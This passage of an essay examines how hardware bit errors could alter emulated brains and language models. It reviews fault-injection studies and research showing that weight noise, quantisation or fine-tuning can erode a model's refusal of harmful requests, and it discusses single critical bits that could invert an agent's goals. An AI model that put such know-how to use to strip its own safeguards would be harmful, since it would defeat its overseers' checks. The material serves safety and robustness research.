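Whole neurons die as well. Neuron counts in the brains of people of different ages suggest that the cortex loses about a tenth of its roughly 20 billion neurons between the ages of 20 and 90, or around 80,000 a day. The brain has 10<sup>15</sup> connections among 86 billion neurons, or about 12,000 outgoing connections per neuron, so these deaths remove about a billion connections a day.

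| Cause | Connections affected per day |
|---|---|
| Bit flips at the Barcelona rate, without correction | 1 million |
| Death of cortical neurons | 1 billion |
| Spine turnover at 4% a month | 1.3 trillion |
| Spine turnover at 5% a day | 50 trillion |

The last two rows apply rates from laboratory animals to all the connections of a human brain, which is a rough assumption. But even at the lowest rate, a brain would replace one of every 36,000 connections in about half an hour.

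The synapses that survive also change in strength. Spines grow and shrink substantially within hours or days, apparently at random. *Randomly fluctuating neural connections may implement a consolidation mechanism* notes that this fits poorly with traditional models of memory, which assume that connections stay the same unless something is learned. Modellers have used random fluctuations of this kind to simulate brain damage, for instance in dementia, although healthy brains apparently tolerate them.

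How they do so is still an open question, as *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* acknowledges. In one proposed model, from *Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning*, a group of strongly connected neurons holds a memory through the total strength of the connections within the group, so the memory does not depend on any particular synapse. These neurons tend to fire together, which keeps their connections strong as individual synapses come and go. The random fluctuations stop other connections from growing without limit. If long-standing values are stored this way, a few wrong connections would hardly affect them.

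However, this tolerance depends on continual upkeep, so an emulation would inherit it only if its program included the processes that maintain groups of connections in a living brain. If the builders froze the connections to keep the copy faithful, it would have no biological turnover, but every bit error would stay until someone repaired it. Turnover may also be less random than it looks. If brains are more likely to keep the synapses that matter most, random bit flips do more harm per connection than turnover does, because they hit important and unimportant connections alike.

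### Damage that no brain suffers

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number can make an emulated connection 65,536 times stronger. A biological synapse can weaken, strengthen or disappear, but it cannot change that much. The estimate of 8 bytes per connection includes 4 bytes for the connection's variables. If these were two 16-bit numbers, about 30,000 flips a day would hit a highest exponent bit. After 80 years without repair, there would be nearly 900 million such flips, enough to give one neuron in a hundred a connection with a wildly wrong value. A neuron with one enormously strong excitatory input would fire whenever that input fired, regardless of its other inputs. It is hard to say whether the disruption would stay with the affected neurons or spread through the network like a seizure. Comparisons with biological noise don't help here, because that noise never strengthens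 a synapse so much.

The program can easily catch absurd values by checking, before it uses a strength, that the value is within the range possible for a real synapse. If it is not, the program can use the nearest permitted value or fetch the original from a saved copy. The program can also check the sign, because a neuron's outgoing connections are nearly always either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Suppose an excitatory connection has a strength of 0.5 and strengths from 0 to 1 are permitted. Of the 16 possible flips, the checks catch the two that give 32,768 and −0.5. The other 14 pass, but the worst of them double the strength or reduce it almost to zero, and living synapses undergo changes of that size.

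The same method works for voltages, but less well. A check for impossible values would catch the flip from −65 to +65 millivolts but miss a flip from −65 to almost zero, because a voltage passes through zero during every normal spike. To catch the second flip, the program would have to look for jumps that are too large for a single time step.

Flips can also corrupt the record of where a connection leads. In a living brain, a new synapse can form only where two neurons nearly touch, but a flipped address could connect a neuron in the visual cortex to one in a distant region. A program could reject addresses outside a neuron's reach, but it would miss a wrong address within that range. Misdirected connections would probably do little harm if they were rare and scattered. Scanning may introduce many more of them than hardware does. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex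 “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, mention that manual checks of the wiring map of a fruit fly larva suggest the map omits some synapses. They warn that even rare errors could add up to lost or distorted memories, depending on how the errors are distributed.

Range checks would not catch a plausible but wrong value in a number that many neurons share. Izhikevich and Edelman's model had a million neurons of only 22 basic types, and each type had its own constants for how its neurons respond to input. An error in one of these constants would alter every neuron of that type at once. The nearest biological equivalents are drugs and genes. Linssen and Koene cite the COMT gene, which carries the instructions for an enzyme that breaks down the signalling chemical dopamine in the front of the brain. People with different common versions of this gene differ in working memory.

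Nolte and colleagues' model circuit was sensitive to the concentration of calcium around its neurons, a shared value that affects the balance between excitation and inhibition. At 1.25 millimoles per litre the circuit behaved like living tissue. At higher concentrations it switched abruptly to erratic bursts in which all the neurons fired together. Flipping a single fraction bit in a 16-bit number turns 1.25 into 1.375, which is probably past the switching point but would pass any reasonable range check.

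The risk is small mainly because there are few shared constants. Twenty-two types with ten 16-bit constants each come to 3,520 bits. At the Barcelona rate, one of these bits would flip about once in 52,000 years. In practice, each processor would keep its own copy. With 14,000 processors, as in the Fudan simulation, a flip would occur in one of the copies about every four years. It would affect several hundred thousand neurons of one type, if the types were equally common. Occasionally comparing the copies would be enough to find the error.

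### What brain injuries show about values

Synaptic turnover shows that a brain can absorb a great deal of scattered change. Concentrated damage from injury or disease sometimes changes a person's values while leaving most abilities intact.

The most famous case of brain damage changing someone's personality is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his brain. He could still walk, talk and remember, but his doctor, John Harlow, reported that a capable and considerate man had become impatient, foul-mouthed and unreliable, and that his friends no longer recognised him as Gage. The evidence is thin, and Gage may have partly recovered, since he later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile.

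A better documented patient is EVR, whom the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. EVR was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour along with part of his frontal lobes, just above the eyes. His intelligence remained well above average, and he did well on the standard laboratory tests for frontal damage. But he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, went through two divorces and could spend hours deciding where to eat. He could still reason sensibly about moral problems when someone described them to him, but he no longer lived by that reasoning.

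Frontotemporal dementia does similar damage slowly. In its behavioural form, the disease usually begins in the frontal lobes or the front of the temporal lobes. People who have it often lose their sympathy, tact and self-restraint years before they have serious trouble with memory or finding their way. Alzheimer's disease typically begins with memory loss. In 2015, the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked relatives of patients with each disease whether the patient still seemed like the same person. The relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported greater change. Changes in moral character accounted for most of the difference, and memory loss for very little.

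The size of the damage is a poor guide to its effect on character. EVR lost a small part of his brain, and people around him thought he had become a different man. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and parents often report that the child's personality and sense of humour remain. The comparison is not quite fair, because children's brains adapt well and the affected half was already diseased, but it suggests that we cannot predict a change in values from the share of connections lost.

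Randomly scattered bit flips would therefore be one of the least threatening forms of damage to an emulated person's values. Their effects would resemble ordinary ageing more than EVR's operation. A failed memory chip could do more concentrated damage, corrupting up to a gigabyte, or about 125 million connections, roughly the number in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Pathologists find dead spots of about this size in the brains of many elderly people, and a single one seldom causes noticeable symptoms. The injuries that changed Gage and EVR were thousands of times larger. Only a long series of unrepaired chip failures in the same region would cause comparable damage, and operators could prevent that by spreading each region's data over many chips.

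### Would the copy become someone else?

Shores expects an emulation to drift away from its original because of the kind of noise in brains. Many recordings of neural activity show pink noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts and each event influences later ones. Shores therefore suggests that the copy might be an entirely different person.

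Shores compares the brain to a slot machine. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a slot machine exactly. If the copy gives the same results as the original in the same order, anyone can use it to predict the original, which is then no longer a game of chance. If the copy gives its own unpredictable results, it keeps a slot machine's most important property but does not reproduce the original's results. An exact copy of a noisy brain would face the same problem.

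Others reply with a dilemma. If a mind is stable enough that a random jostling of atoms makes no important difference to what the person thinks and decides, then small errors in the copy make no important difference either. If a mind is unstable, thermal noise already sways its decisions, so the copy's errors replace one source of chance with another, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer the original source.

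The experiments support Shores on one point, that a copy's detailed activity would differ from the original's almost immediately. But runs of Nolte and colleagues' model also diverged from each other when resumed from the same saved state. If a person could live the same minute twice, her neurons would presumably fire differently the second time, and nobody would say that she had become someone else. To show that noise threatens identity, Shores would need evidence that it changes lasting character. People's lives suggest that it doesn't, since most people remain recognisable to their friends after living with very noisy brains for 80 years.

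Wild randomness may describe hardware errors better than it describes brains. A neuron's voltage and firing rate have physical limits, so noise cannot push them arbitrarily far, but a floating-point number has no such limits. If each of the 16 bits in a strength of 0.5 is equally likely to flip, the average change is about 2,000, and almost all of it comes from a single bit. Most errors are negligible and a few are gigantic, as in Mandelbrot's examples from the stock market. Range checks are valuable because they make this randomness mild.

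A brain can be unstable in its detailed activity but stable in its habits of choice, and the dilemma treats stability as a single property. This does not weaken the argument much for errors in the state, because they are few compared with the brain's own noise and, with range checks, most are no larger than that noise.

Errors in the parameters fit the argument less well. Thermal noise pushes a neuron in different directions from moment to moment, so its effects tend to cancel, but a wrong parameter pushes in the same direction every time the mind uses it. If the parameter were a shared constant, or one of many damaged connections in a region like the one EVR lost, the person could become steadily more reckless or less sympathetic. In that case, the error would have done more than replace one source of chance with another. Human lives also provide evidence for only about a century, so an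 emulation that ran for five hundred years would rely on an upkeep process that nobody has observed for that long.

### Measuring whether the person is still the same

Linssen and Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, a brain emulation group, propose two sets of tests to measure fidelity, the degree to which an emulation matches the original person. The first set compares activity at the network level, including how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes are distributed, how strongly neurons' activity is correlated, and how the network responds to stimuli. These measures are statistical, so two runs can score alike even if no spike occurs at the same moment in both.

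A network can look normal by some common measures after a profound change in how it works, so those measures are not sufficient on their own. When Engelken and colleagues changed how abruptly their model neurons started a spike, the network went from strongly chaotic to nearly stable, but the distribution of firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly changed.

The second set tests the person, using standard tests of memory, language, planning, attention and movement, along with tests of social understanding and helpfulness and questions about private memories. The emulation's results should closely match the original's, even where the original did poorly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene expect that being uploaded would itself change a person's needs, desires and goals, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately after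 the procedure and comparing later results with that baseline from the emulation.

Linssen and Koene also note that variants of an emulation with fewer bits per number or a longer time step are easy to run and compare. Researchers could study hardware errors the same way, by flipping bits in one copy at a known rate, leaving a second copy undamaged and giving both the same tests. Noise alone would make the results vary, so they would need several undamaged runs to measure that variation, and only a larger difference would count as damage. Engineers already inject faults into artificial neural networks in a similar way. Doing this to an emulated person would be ethically fraught, because the damaged copy might be a person too.

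Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient, and the case of EVR shows why. One test they list, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, requires a person to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when the rule changes. EVR, an accountant, passed it. He would have appeared healthy on tests of this kind, although his family and business partners could see that he had changed. A test for value drift would have to record the trade-offs a person makes over months, in choices with real consequences, and compare them with those the same person made before.

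## What bit errors do to large language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best available test of what hardware errors might do to a digital mind. Nobody can flip bits in an emulated person, but researchers regularly flip them in these models. The models can have billions of parameters, usually called weights, and they learned their dispositions from examples rather than from written rules. A researcher can damage a model, ask it the same questions as before, restore it from an intact copy and damage it somewhere else.

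A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, often about 30, and each layer multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of weights. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are the model's state. The final step gives every possible next token a score. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

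Developers train most chat models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. A much shorter second stage teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusal is the closest thing to a value that researchers have measured under random damage. It resembles a value because it is a fairly stable pattern of choice in which the model gives up one aim, helping the user, for another.

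Models also differ from brains. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so its connections do not turn over, but no process maintains them either. Its calculations have almost no background noise to hide a small error. Most of the models in these experiments use every weight for every token, whereas few of a brain's neurons fire at any moment. The results therefore apply more directly to engineered digital minds than to copies of brains.

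### Fault injection

The standard method for studying bit errors is fault injection, in which researchers introduce an error on purpose and compare the result with an error-free run. The simplest way is to change a weight or an activation in the model. Changing a bit in a register, which holds numbers the processor is working on, is more realistic. Researchers can also simulate the chip's circuits, but that is too slow for a large model. A run with an injected error may produce the same output as the error-free run, produce a different output without any warning, or crash.

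Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in the weights and activations of three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. They used thirteen sets of questions on reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming, and ran each question ten times with the flip in a random place. The models always output the token with the highest score, so token selection added no randomness to the answers.

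Most bit flips made no difference. The largest average loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 4.25 percentage points, from 83.7% to 79.5% on a set of yes-or-no questions. The largest loss on tasks with longer answers was 5.01 points, on a programming test where the undamaged models scored 42.4%.

These averages include a few very harmful flips. In the 16-bit format described earlier, flipping the highest exponent bit caused nearly all the serious damage. When Huang and colleagues flipped that bit in the activations of Phi, a Microsoft model, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 84% to 63%. Flips in any other position left it above 80%. Models recovered best when they stored whole numbers and worst when they used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits instead of five. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

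Errors in weights and activations had different effects, much as one would expect from the difference between parameters and state. An activation error was most harmful when it occurred as the model chose the first token of its answer, which in a multiple-choice question is the whole answer. In longer answers, the effect of an activation error often disappeared if the model still picked the right token, but a wrong weight affected every token that followed. When a bit flipped while the model was reading a programming task, accuracy averaged 40.2% with an activation error and 38.2% with a weight error.

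Faults also did more damage at some steps of a long answer than at others. In one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but fell by up to 10% at two. The researchers suspect that such steps produce tokens that later reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation.

The effect of an error also depended on where in the model it occurred. Later layers often diluted errors from the early and middle layers, but the last three or four layers had few or no layers after them to dilute their errors. Steps that reduce a long list of numbers to a shorter one were especially vulnerable because they concentrate the error.

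Huang and colleagues also tested a larger model that divides its weights among "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. Weight errors did less harm in this model because many landed in experts that were not in use. The component that selects the experts was very sensitive to errors but makes up less than 0.1% of the weights, much like the shared constants of an emulated brain.

### Flips inside the processor

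The results look much worse when the flips occur in registers. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights, running each model 4,000 times with one to eight random flips per run. On average, 21.7% of runs with one flip crashed or produced different output, as did 85.6% of runs with eight.

This increase is about what one would expect if each flip acted independently. If one flip has a 21.7% chance of disturbing a run, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

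1 − (1 − 0.217)<sup>8</sup> = 0.859,

or 85.9%. There is no sign in these averages that several flips make each other worse.

Most of the disturbed runs crashed. Registers hold memory addresses as well as weights and activations, and a program that uses a wrong address often tries to read memory it can't access. In a separate test of 18,000 single flips, 3,000 per model, only 200 runs (about 1%) finished with wrong output. Chai and colleagues traced 89% of these silent errors to wrong numbers and the rest to wrong addresses. In one example, a flip changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10<sup>37</sup>.

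Crashes are less worrying than silent errors for a digital mind, because its operators would notice a crash. These tests produced roughly twenty crashes for every silent error. The ratio might differ in an emulation, because a bit flip could misdirect a connection without crashing the program.

Results from these models are hard to extrapolate to something the size of a brain. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each family failed less often overall, but on some tasks it lost accuracy faster as the number of bit flips increased. The most sensitive layers also varied. In one model with 3.2 billion weights, the first layer was the most sensitive, which does not fit Huang and colleagues' finding that early errors tend to fade.

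### Rare collapses

A model can survive a very large number of random bit flips and still break if a few particular bits flip. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, with its weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers. Each bit had a 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> chance of flipping. The layers they tested contain about 85 million weights, so a typical trial had about 200,000 flips. The share of bits flipped was roughly 700 times the share that would be wrong after 80 years at the Barcelona rate without repair.

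Liu and Chen measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst trial.

Liu and Chen then took some of the collapsed models and replayed their flips separately, and found single bits that could cause a collapse alone. In the cases they traced, the damaged weights all multiplied the same activation. Its value reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a weight is wrong by Δw and the model multiplies it by an activation x, the result is wrong by

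Δy = x × Δw,

so the same error did at least 30 times as much damage there as in a neighbouring weight.

If every collapse came from a single critical bit, the 5.2% collapse rate would mean the model has about 180 critical bits, or one in every four million. The true number is uncertain because Liu and Chen traced only some of the collapses. Bit flips chosen by an attacker do far more harm than the same number of random ones.

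| Experiment | Where the bits flipped | What counted as damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One flip in a weight or activation | Wrong answers | Accuracy up to 5 points lower |
| Chai and colleagues | One flip in a register | A crash or any changed token | 21.7% of runs |
| Chai and colleagues | Eight flips in registers | A crash or any changed token | 85.6% of runs |
| Liu and Chen | About 200,000 flips in 8-bit weights | Perplexity above 100 | 5.2% of trials |

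Eight flips in registers disturbed far more runs than 200,000 flips in stored weights. Liu and Chen's flips could not change a memory address, so they were much less likely to crash the program. Their 8-bit numbers also had no exponent, which limited how much a flip could change a weight. Chai and colleagues also counted a run as disturbed if a single token changed, even if the answer was still right. To interpret an error rate for a digital mind, we need to know which kind of data the errors hit and how the machine stores it.

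### Errors during training

These experiments all used models that had finished training. An error during training can become part of what the model learns. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts some text, and a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction. A program called the optimiser uses this list of changes, called the gradient, to update the weights.

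Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the forward and backward passes while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Errors in the forward pass usually had only a brief effect, but errors in the backward pass directly affected the weight updates and could do lasting harm. Even when a model's predictions were no worse, its weights ended up different from those of the same model trained without faults.

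In a stress test of 10,000 training steps, faults struck the backward pass about once every 100 steps. The damaged models finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind undamaged ones in performance, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. When the researchers repeated any step that looked suspicious, the models did as well as undamaged ones.

A fault can also stop learning altogether. The optimiser keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides each update by the square root of that average. If one corrupted gradient makes the average infinite, every later update to the weight is zero. Developers usually prevent this by shrinking large gradients. If the gradient g has a total length ‖G‖ above a limit τ, they replace it with

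g × τ/‖G‖.

But when the faults Altenbernd and colleagues studied made ‖G‖ infinite, this formula gave zero, and the model learned nothing from that step's examples. An emulated brain would also need stored numbers to control its learning. An error in these numbers might freeze a group of connections at their current strengths, and the person would seem unchanged until she needed to learn something that depended on those connections.

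Real hardware defects are subtler than most injected faults. Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on the defective machines described earlier and on healthy ones. Developers monitor training by its loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss was practically identical on all the machines, but the weights on the defective ones gradually drifted away from those on the healthy ones. The weights drifted at a similar speed on most defective machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Apparently an error changed the weights slightly, and further training amplified the difference. One extra spike had a similar effect in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulated brain.

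The errors changed the model's weights but usually did not reduce its ability. Ma and colleagues also gave an existing model extra training on six sets of questions, and most of the versions from defective machines scored about as well as the version from a healthy machine. On a mathematics test, the versions that the errors had affected disagreed with the healthy version on 35% to 42% of the questions. Merely changing the order of the training examples on a healthy machine had a larger effect, producing disagreement on 57% of the questions.

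One model's loss shot up near the end of training on a set of reading questions, and the model then got every test question wrong. Two others had similar spikes earlier in training but recovered, because the rest of the training kept pushing them towards right answers. A digital mind that lost a skill might relearn it in the same way, since failure would show that something was wrong, but there might be no such pressure to restore a lost value. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Altenbernd and colleagues tested whether errors in training affect a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests.

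### Do values fail before abilities?

If errors damaged a mind's values before its abilities, the damage could go unnoticed for a long time. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, made an early attempt to compare the two. They took four chat models and moved all the weights of each a certain distance in a random direction:

θ′ = θ + αd.

Here θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the altered ones. In each layer, the random direction d has the same length (the square root of the sum of the squares) as the weights, so an α of 0.1 changes that layer's weights by a tenth of their length.

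After each change, Peng and colleagues gave the model 80 harmful requests. Refusal stayed intact for small values of α, then collapsed almost at once when α passed a threshold. They called the region within the threshold the safety basin. The model's ability, however, was best at α = 0 and declined gradually in every direction. These results suggest that slight random damage affects ability first, but somewhat greater damage can remove a model's refusals while it still writes fluently.

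Bit flips are not the same as small changes to every weight, but one can compare their sizes. If a share p of a layer's weights each change by r times their own size, and the weights are of similar size, then

α = r√p.

A model that ran for 80 years at the Barcelona rate without repair would have one wrong 16-bit weight in about 140,000. If every flip reversed a sign, r would be 2 and α about 0.005. Peng and colleagues found that models had broken down completely by an α of 0.5, so this is a very small change. Flipping the highest exponent bit of just one weight changes that weight by 65,536 times its own size. As a vector, a layer with 16 million similar weights is about 4,000 times as long as a single weight, so this one flip gives an α of about 16. A range check would protect against a change this large, but the safety basin would not.

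The basin is also wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model stays safe much further along the direction in which safety training moved its weights than along harmful directions. Random errors are unlikely to line up with a harmful direction because a model's weights can move in billions of directions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can line up with one much more easily. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) summarises earlier findings as showing that random changes within the basin leave safety intact, but fine-tuning moves the weights out of it.

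Even harmless training examples can have this effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned a model on 3,000 ordinary instructions chosen at random. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, and its average safety margin under random changes fell from 78.5 to 57 on a scale of 100. A mind that learns could therefore become less tolerant of hardware errors over time, even if it learned nothing harmful.

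More recent work suggests that refusal does not always stay intact up to a sharp threshold of damage. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights or activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model. They also rounded its weights to four bits, a common way to save memory. They measured ability by the average score on eleven standard tests. Their two measures of harm were how often a trained classifier judged that the model had carried out a harmful request, and how often the answer did not begin with a typical refusal phrase.

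| Damage | Ability | Harmful requests carried out | Answers without a typical refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| Strongest weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Second-strongest activation noise | 56.9% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Strongest activation noise | 51.8% | 23.3% | 56.0% |

The results of rounding the weights support the view that values fail first, because rounding hardly reduced the model's ability but doubled the number of harmful requests it carried out. The results of adding noise to the weights depend on the measure used. The number of harmful requests the model carried out rose by more than half, but the share it avoided fell from 89% to 83%, which is proportionally less than the drop in its ability.

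Refusal weakened gradually here, while Peng and colleagues saw a sudden drop. The choice of requests may partly explain the difference. If each request has its own threshold, the model will stop refusing similar requests at about the same point and more varied requests one by one. In that case, a digital person would lose her resistance to some temptations well before others.

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) make a stronger case that values are more fragile than reasoning. They added random noise to the activations of a range of models and found that harmful output rose by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. However, they did not measure both in the same model. They tested reasoning on a model that complied with 71% of harmful requests even without noise, so it had little restraint to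 lose. It solved 4 of 15 competition mathematics problems without noise, about the same with a little noise, and only one or two with more.

### Broken answers and changed aims

A model may stop refusing harmful requests because it is producing nonsense, not because its values have become worse. A test that only looks for phrases of refusal will count that nonsense as compliance. Between the last two rows of Liu and colleagues' results, as activation noise increased, answers without a typical refusal rose from 31.5% to 56%, but the classifier found slightly fewer harmful requests carried out. Many of the additional answers were probably too garbled to help anyone do harm.

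One of Shahani and Scheutz's models, Qwen2.5, skipped the dangerous stage. At every noise level they tried, it refused coherently, gave incoherent output, or gave no output. A digital mind that failed like this would be easier to look after, because its keepers would see that it was broken before it did anything it would once have rejected.

Fluent compliance with harmful requests is closer to a change of values, but the model has lost a restraint rather than gained a new goal. Safety training makes relatively small changes to the weights, and a model that loses their effect tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining, which is to continue whatever text it receives. This resembles the loss of self-restraint in frontotemporal dementia more than a conversion to a new cause.

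After a bit flip, a DeepSeek model in Huang and colleagues' experiment sometimes answered in Chinese instead of English. This is the clearest coherent change of another kind, and it is harmless. Both languages were common in the model's training data, so the error seems to have switched it from one well-learned language to another. In these experiments, researchers reported no random error that gave a model a new aim which it then pursued consistently. But they mostly measured accuracy and refusal over short exchanges, where such an aim would be easy to miss.

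How a mind acquired its values may affect how easily errors remove them. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that Qwen2.5 held up better because its final training included online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers. But that is only one model, and another that they trained for longer on mathematics problems withstood strong noise no better. An emulated person's values would have developed over decades along with her memories and skills, so they may not be a late, shallow addition that errors could easily remove. A designed mind that learned its restraint in a short last stage of training would be more likely to lose it to errors.

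## How values are stored, and when one error could reverse them

Random damage weakened language models' restraint, but researchers reported no case in which it made a model pursue the opposite of its former aims. Scattered errors are unlikely to cause such a reversal, because they push a mind's many dispositions in different directions. A single error could cause one only if the mind stores its values in a way that lets one small part control the direction of all the rest.

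A mind's values could be spread through all its parameters, as they seem to be in brains. An engineered mind could instead have an explicit goal function, code that scores every outcome, while the rest of the system looks for actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes. Or a mind could keep a statement of its values in a separate file and consult it while the rest of the mind keeps changing.

### An agent that maximises a score

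Suppose an agent has to choose among 100 options. Each option has 1,000 features, such as its cost or the number of people it helps, and the agent has a small preference about each feature. It adds them up to get a score:

S = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>1000</sub>x<sub>1000</sub>.

Here x<sub>1</sub> is the amount of the first feature and w<sub>1</sub> is how strongly the agent wants it. The agent picks the option with the highest score. If every preference has a strength of 0.5, and the features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of the 100 options scores about 40 on average and the worst about −40. A random pick would average 0. The table gives the results of three errors, scored by the agent's original preferences.

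| Error | What the agent picks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The best option | 40 |
| One preference changes sign | The same option, about nine times in ten | 0.1 lower |
| One preference becomes 65,536 times stronger | The option with the most of that feature | 1 |
| The total changes sign | The worst option | −40 |

Reversing one preference hardly matters because the other 999 still determine the agent's choices. Making one preference enormously strong causes the agent to obsess over it, and its choices are no better than random in every other respect. Of these errors, only reversing the total makes the agent do worse than chance. It still calculates every score correctly and compares all the options, so it finds the worst one as reliably as it used to find the best. Greater ability makes the result worse. With 10,000 options to search, the undamaged agent would reach about 61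 and the reversed one about −61.

The sign of the total is a critical bit, and the program code may contain others. To find the highest score, a program typically checks the options one by one and keeps any that beats the best so far. On the x86 processors common in PCs and servers, one form of the instruction "jump if greater" has the code 01111111, and its opposite has the code 01111110. Flipping the last bit could make the program keep the lower-scoring option each time and finish with the worst one.

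In *An experimental study of security vulnerabilities caused by errors* (2001), Xu, Chen and colleagues tested flips of this kind in the code two server programs use to check users' identities. Of the errors that took effect, 43% to 62% crashed the program, but 1% to 2% left a permanent security hole. A major reason for the holes was that some branch instructions differ by only one bit. The researchers designed a new encoding to reduce or remove this problem.

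At the Barcelona rate, a given bit would flip about once in 200 million years. If each of 14,000 processors had its own copy of the bit, one copy would flip about once in 14,000 years. The error would affect only the work that depended on that copy.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro, an AI researcher, argues that any change to an explicit goal function would completely change a system's future behaviour. One example is an agent that loves books until a mutation gives it the goal of burning them. Judging by the toy agent, this seems true of a change to the sign but not of a change to one small preference among a thousand. Omohundro also expects advanced systems to make their goals explicit even if their designers did not, so that their later versions will serve the same goals. A mind that began with scattered values might then create a critical bit, though it would also have a strong reason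 to guard it.

### Values spread through the parameters

Brains have no known equivalent of the sign bit. An unknown but probably large share of the connections contributes to a person's values, so in an emulation of 8,000 terabytes the values could occupy up to 6.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. Reversing one connection is like reversing one of the toy agent's preferences, except that a brain has vastly more connections than the agent has preferences. An error in a critical bit of a shared constant could do serious harm, but it would probably disrupt the person's abilities as well. The disadvantage of values being spread so widely is that the person's keepers could not give them special protection and would have to protect the whole brain to the same standard.

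A model's values can be spread across many neurons and still depend more on some than on others. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to shift a language model's values by strengthening neurons linked to one side of a value and suppressing those linked to the other. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) describes a similar method that edits only a small set of neurons that support or oppose a value. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an artificial neural network that navigates mazes to find cheese. They concluded that its goals were redundant and distributed, yet they could redirect it by changing a single activation. To have the same effect, a hardware error would have to change the right activation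 to a suitable value, and the next step of the calculation would overwrite that change.

Many neurons can also shift together. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, examined a pattern of activity in Qwen2.5 models that goes with broadly harmful answers. When they added the pattern to a model that did not otherwise show it, 2.8% of its answers were harmful, compared with about 1.1% for a random pattern of the same strength. Removing it from a model that had learned from openly harmful examples cut harmful answers from 21% to 10%. But in another experiment, pushing a model away from the pattern during training raised harmful answers from about 24% to 50%. Random bit flips would rarely reproduce a coordinated change across so many activations.

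Reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers during training, combine the two designs. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, describe how they work. A network with billions of weights turns a question and an answer into a list of activations h, and a final list of weights w turns these into one score:

r = w · h.

Knowledge of good answers is spread across the network, but all of it passes through a single number. Puri and Prakash trained one reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. Before this training, the model never preferred the harmful answer in their tests, which covered eight fields of advice. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in about 88% of cases if the examples were medical and over 95% if they were financial, while its score on a general benchmark fell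 by only about five points. The same examples had less effect on an ordinary language model with the same origin, whose preference for harmful answers rose from 25% to between 54% and 71%, depending on the examples and the training method.

This result shows that a network can reverse many of its preferences and keep most of its skill. The reversal came from learning, however, so it does not show that a bit flip could have the same effect. The final weights w barely changed, and the reversal happened mainly in how the rest of the network represented the answers. If a hardware error flipped the sign of the score r itself, the model would misjudge only one answer, because it calculates each score separately.

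### Values in a separate file

*AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility of artificial minds whose goals are cleanly separated from the rest of their thinking, so that they can learn new facts without changing what they want. One way to do this is to store their values in a file. A 50,000-word text file would take up about 2.4 million bits, and at the Barcelona rate one of those bits would flip about every 80 years.

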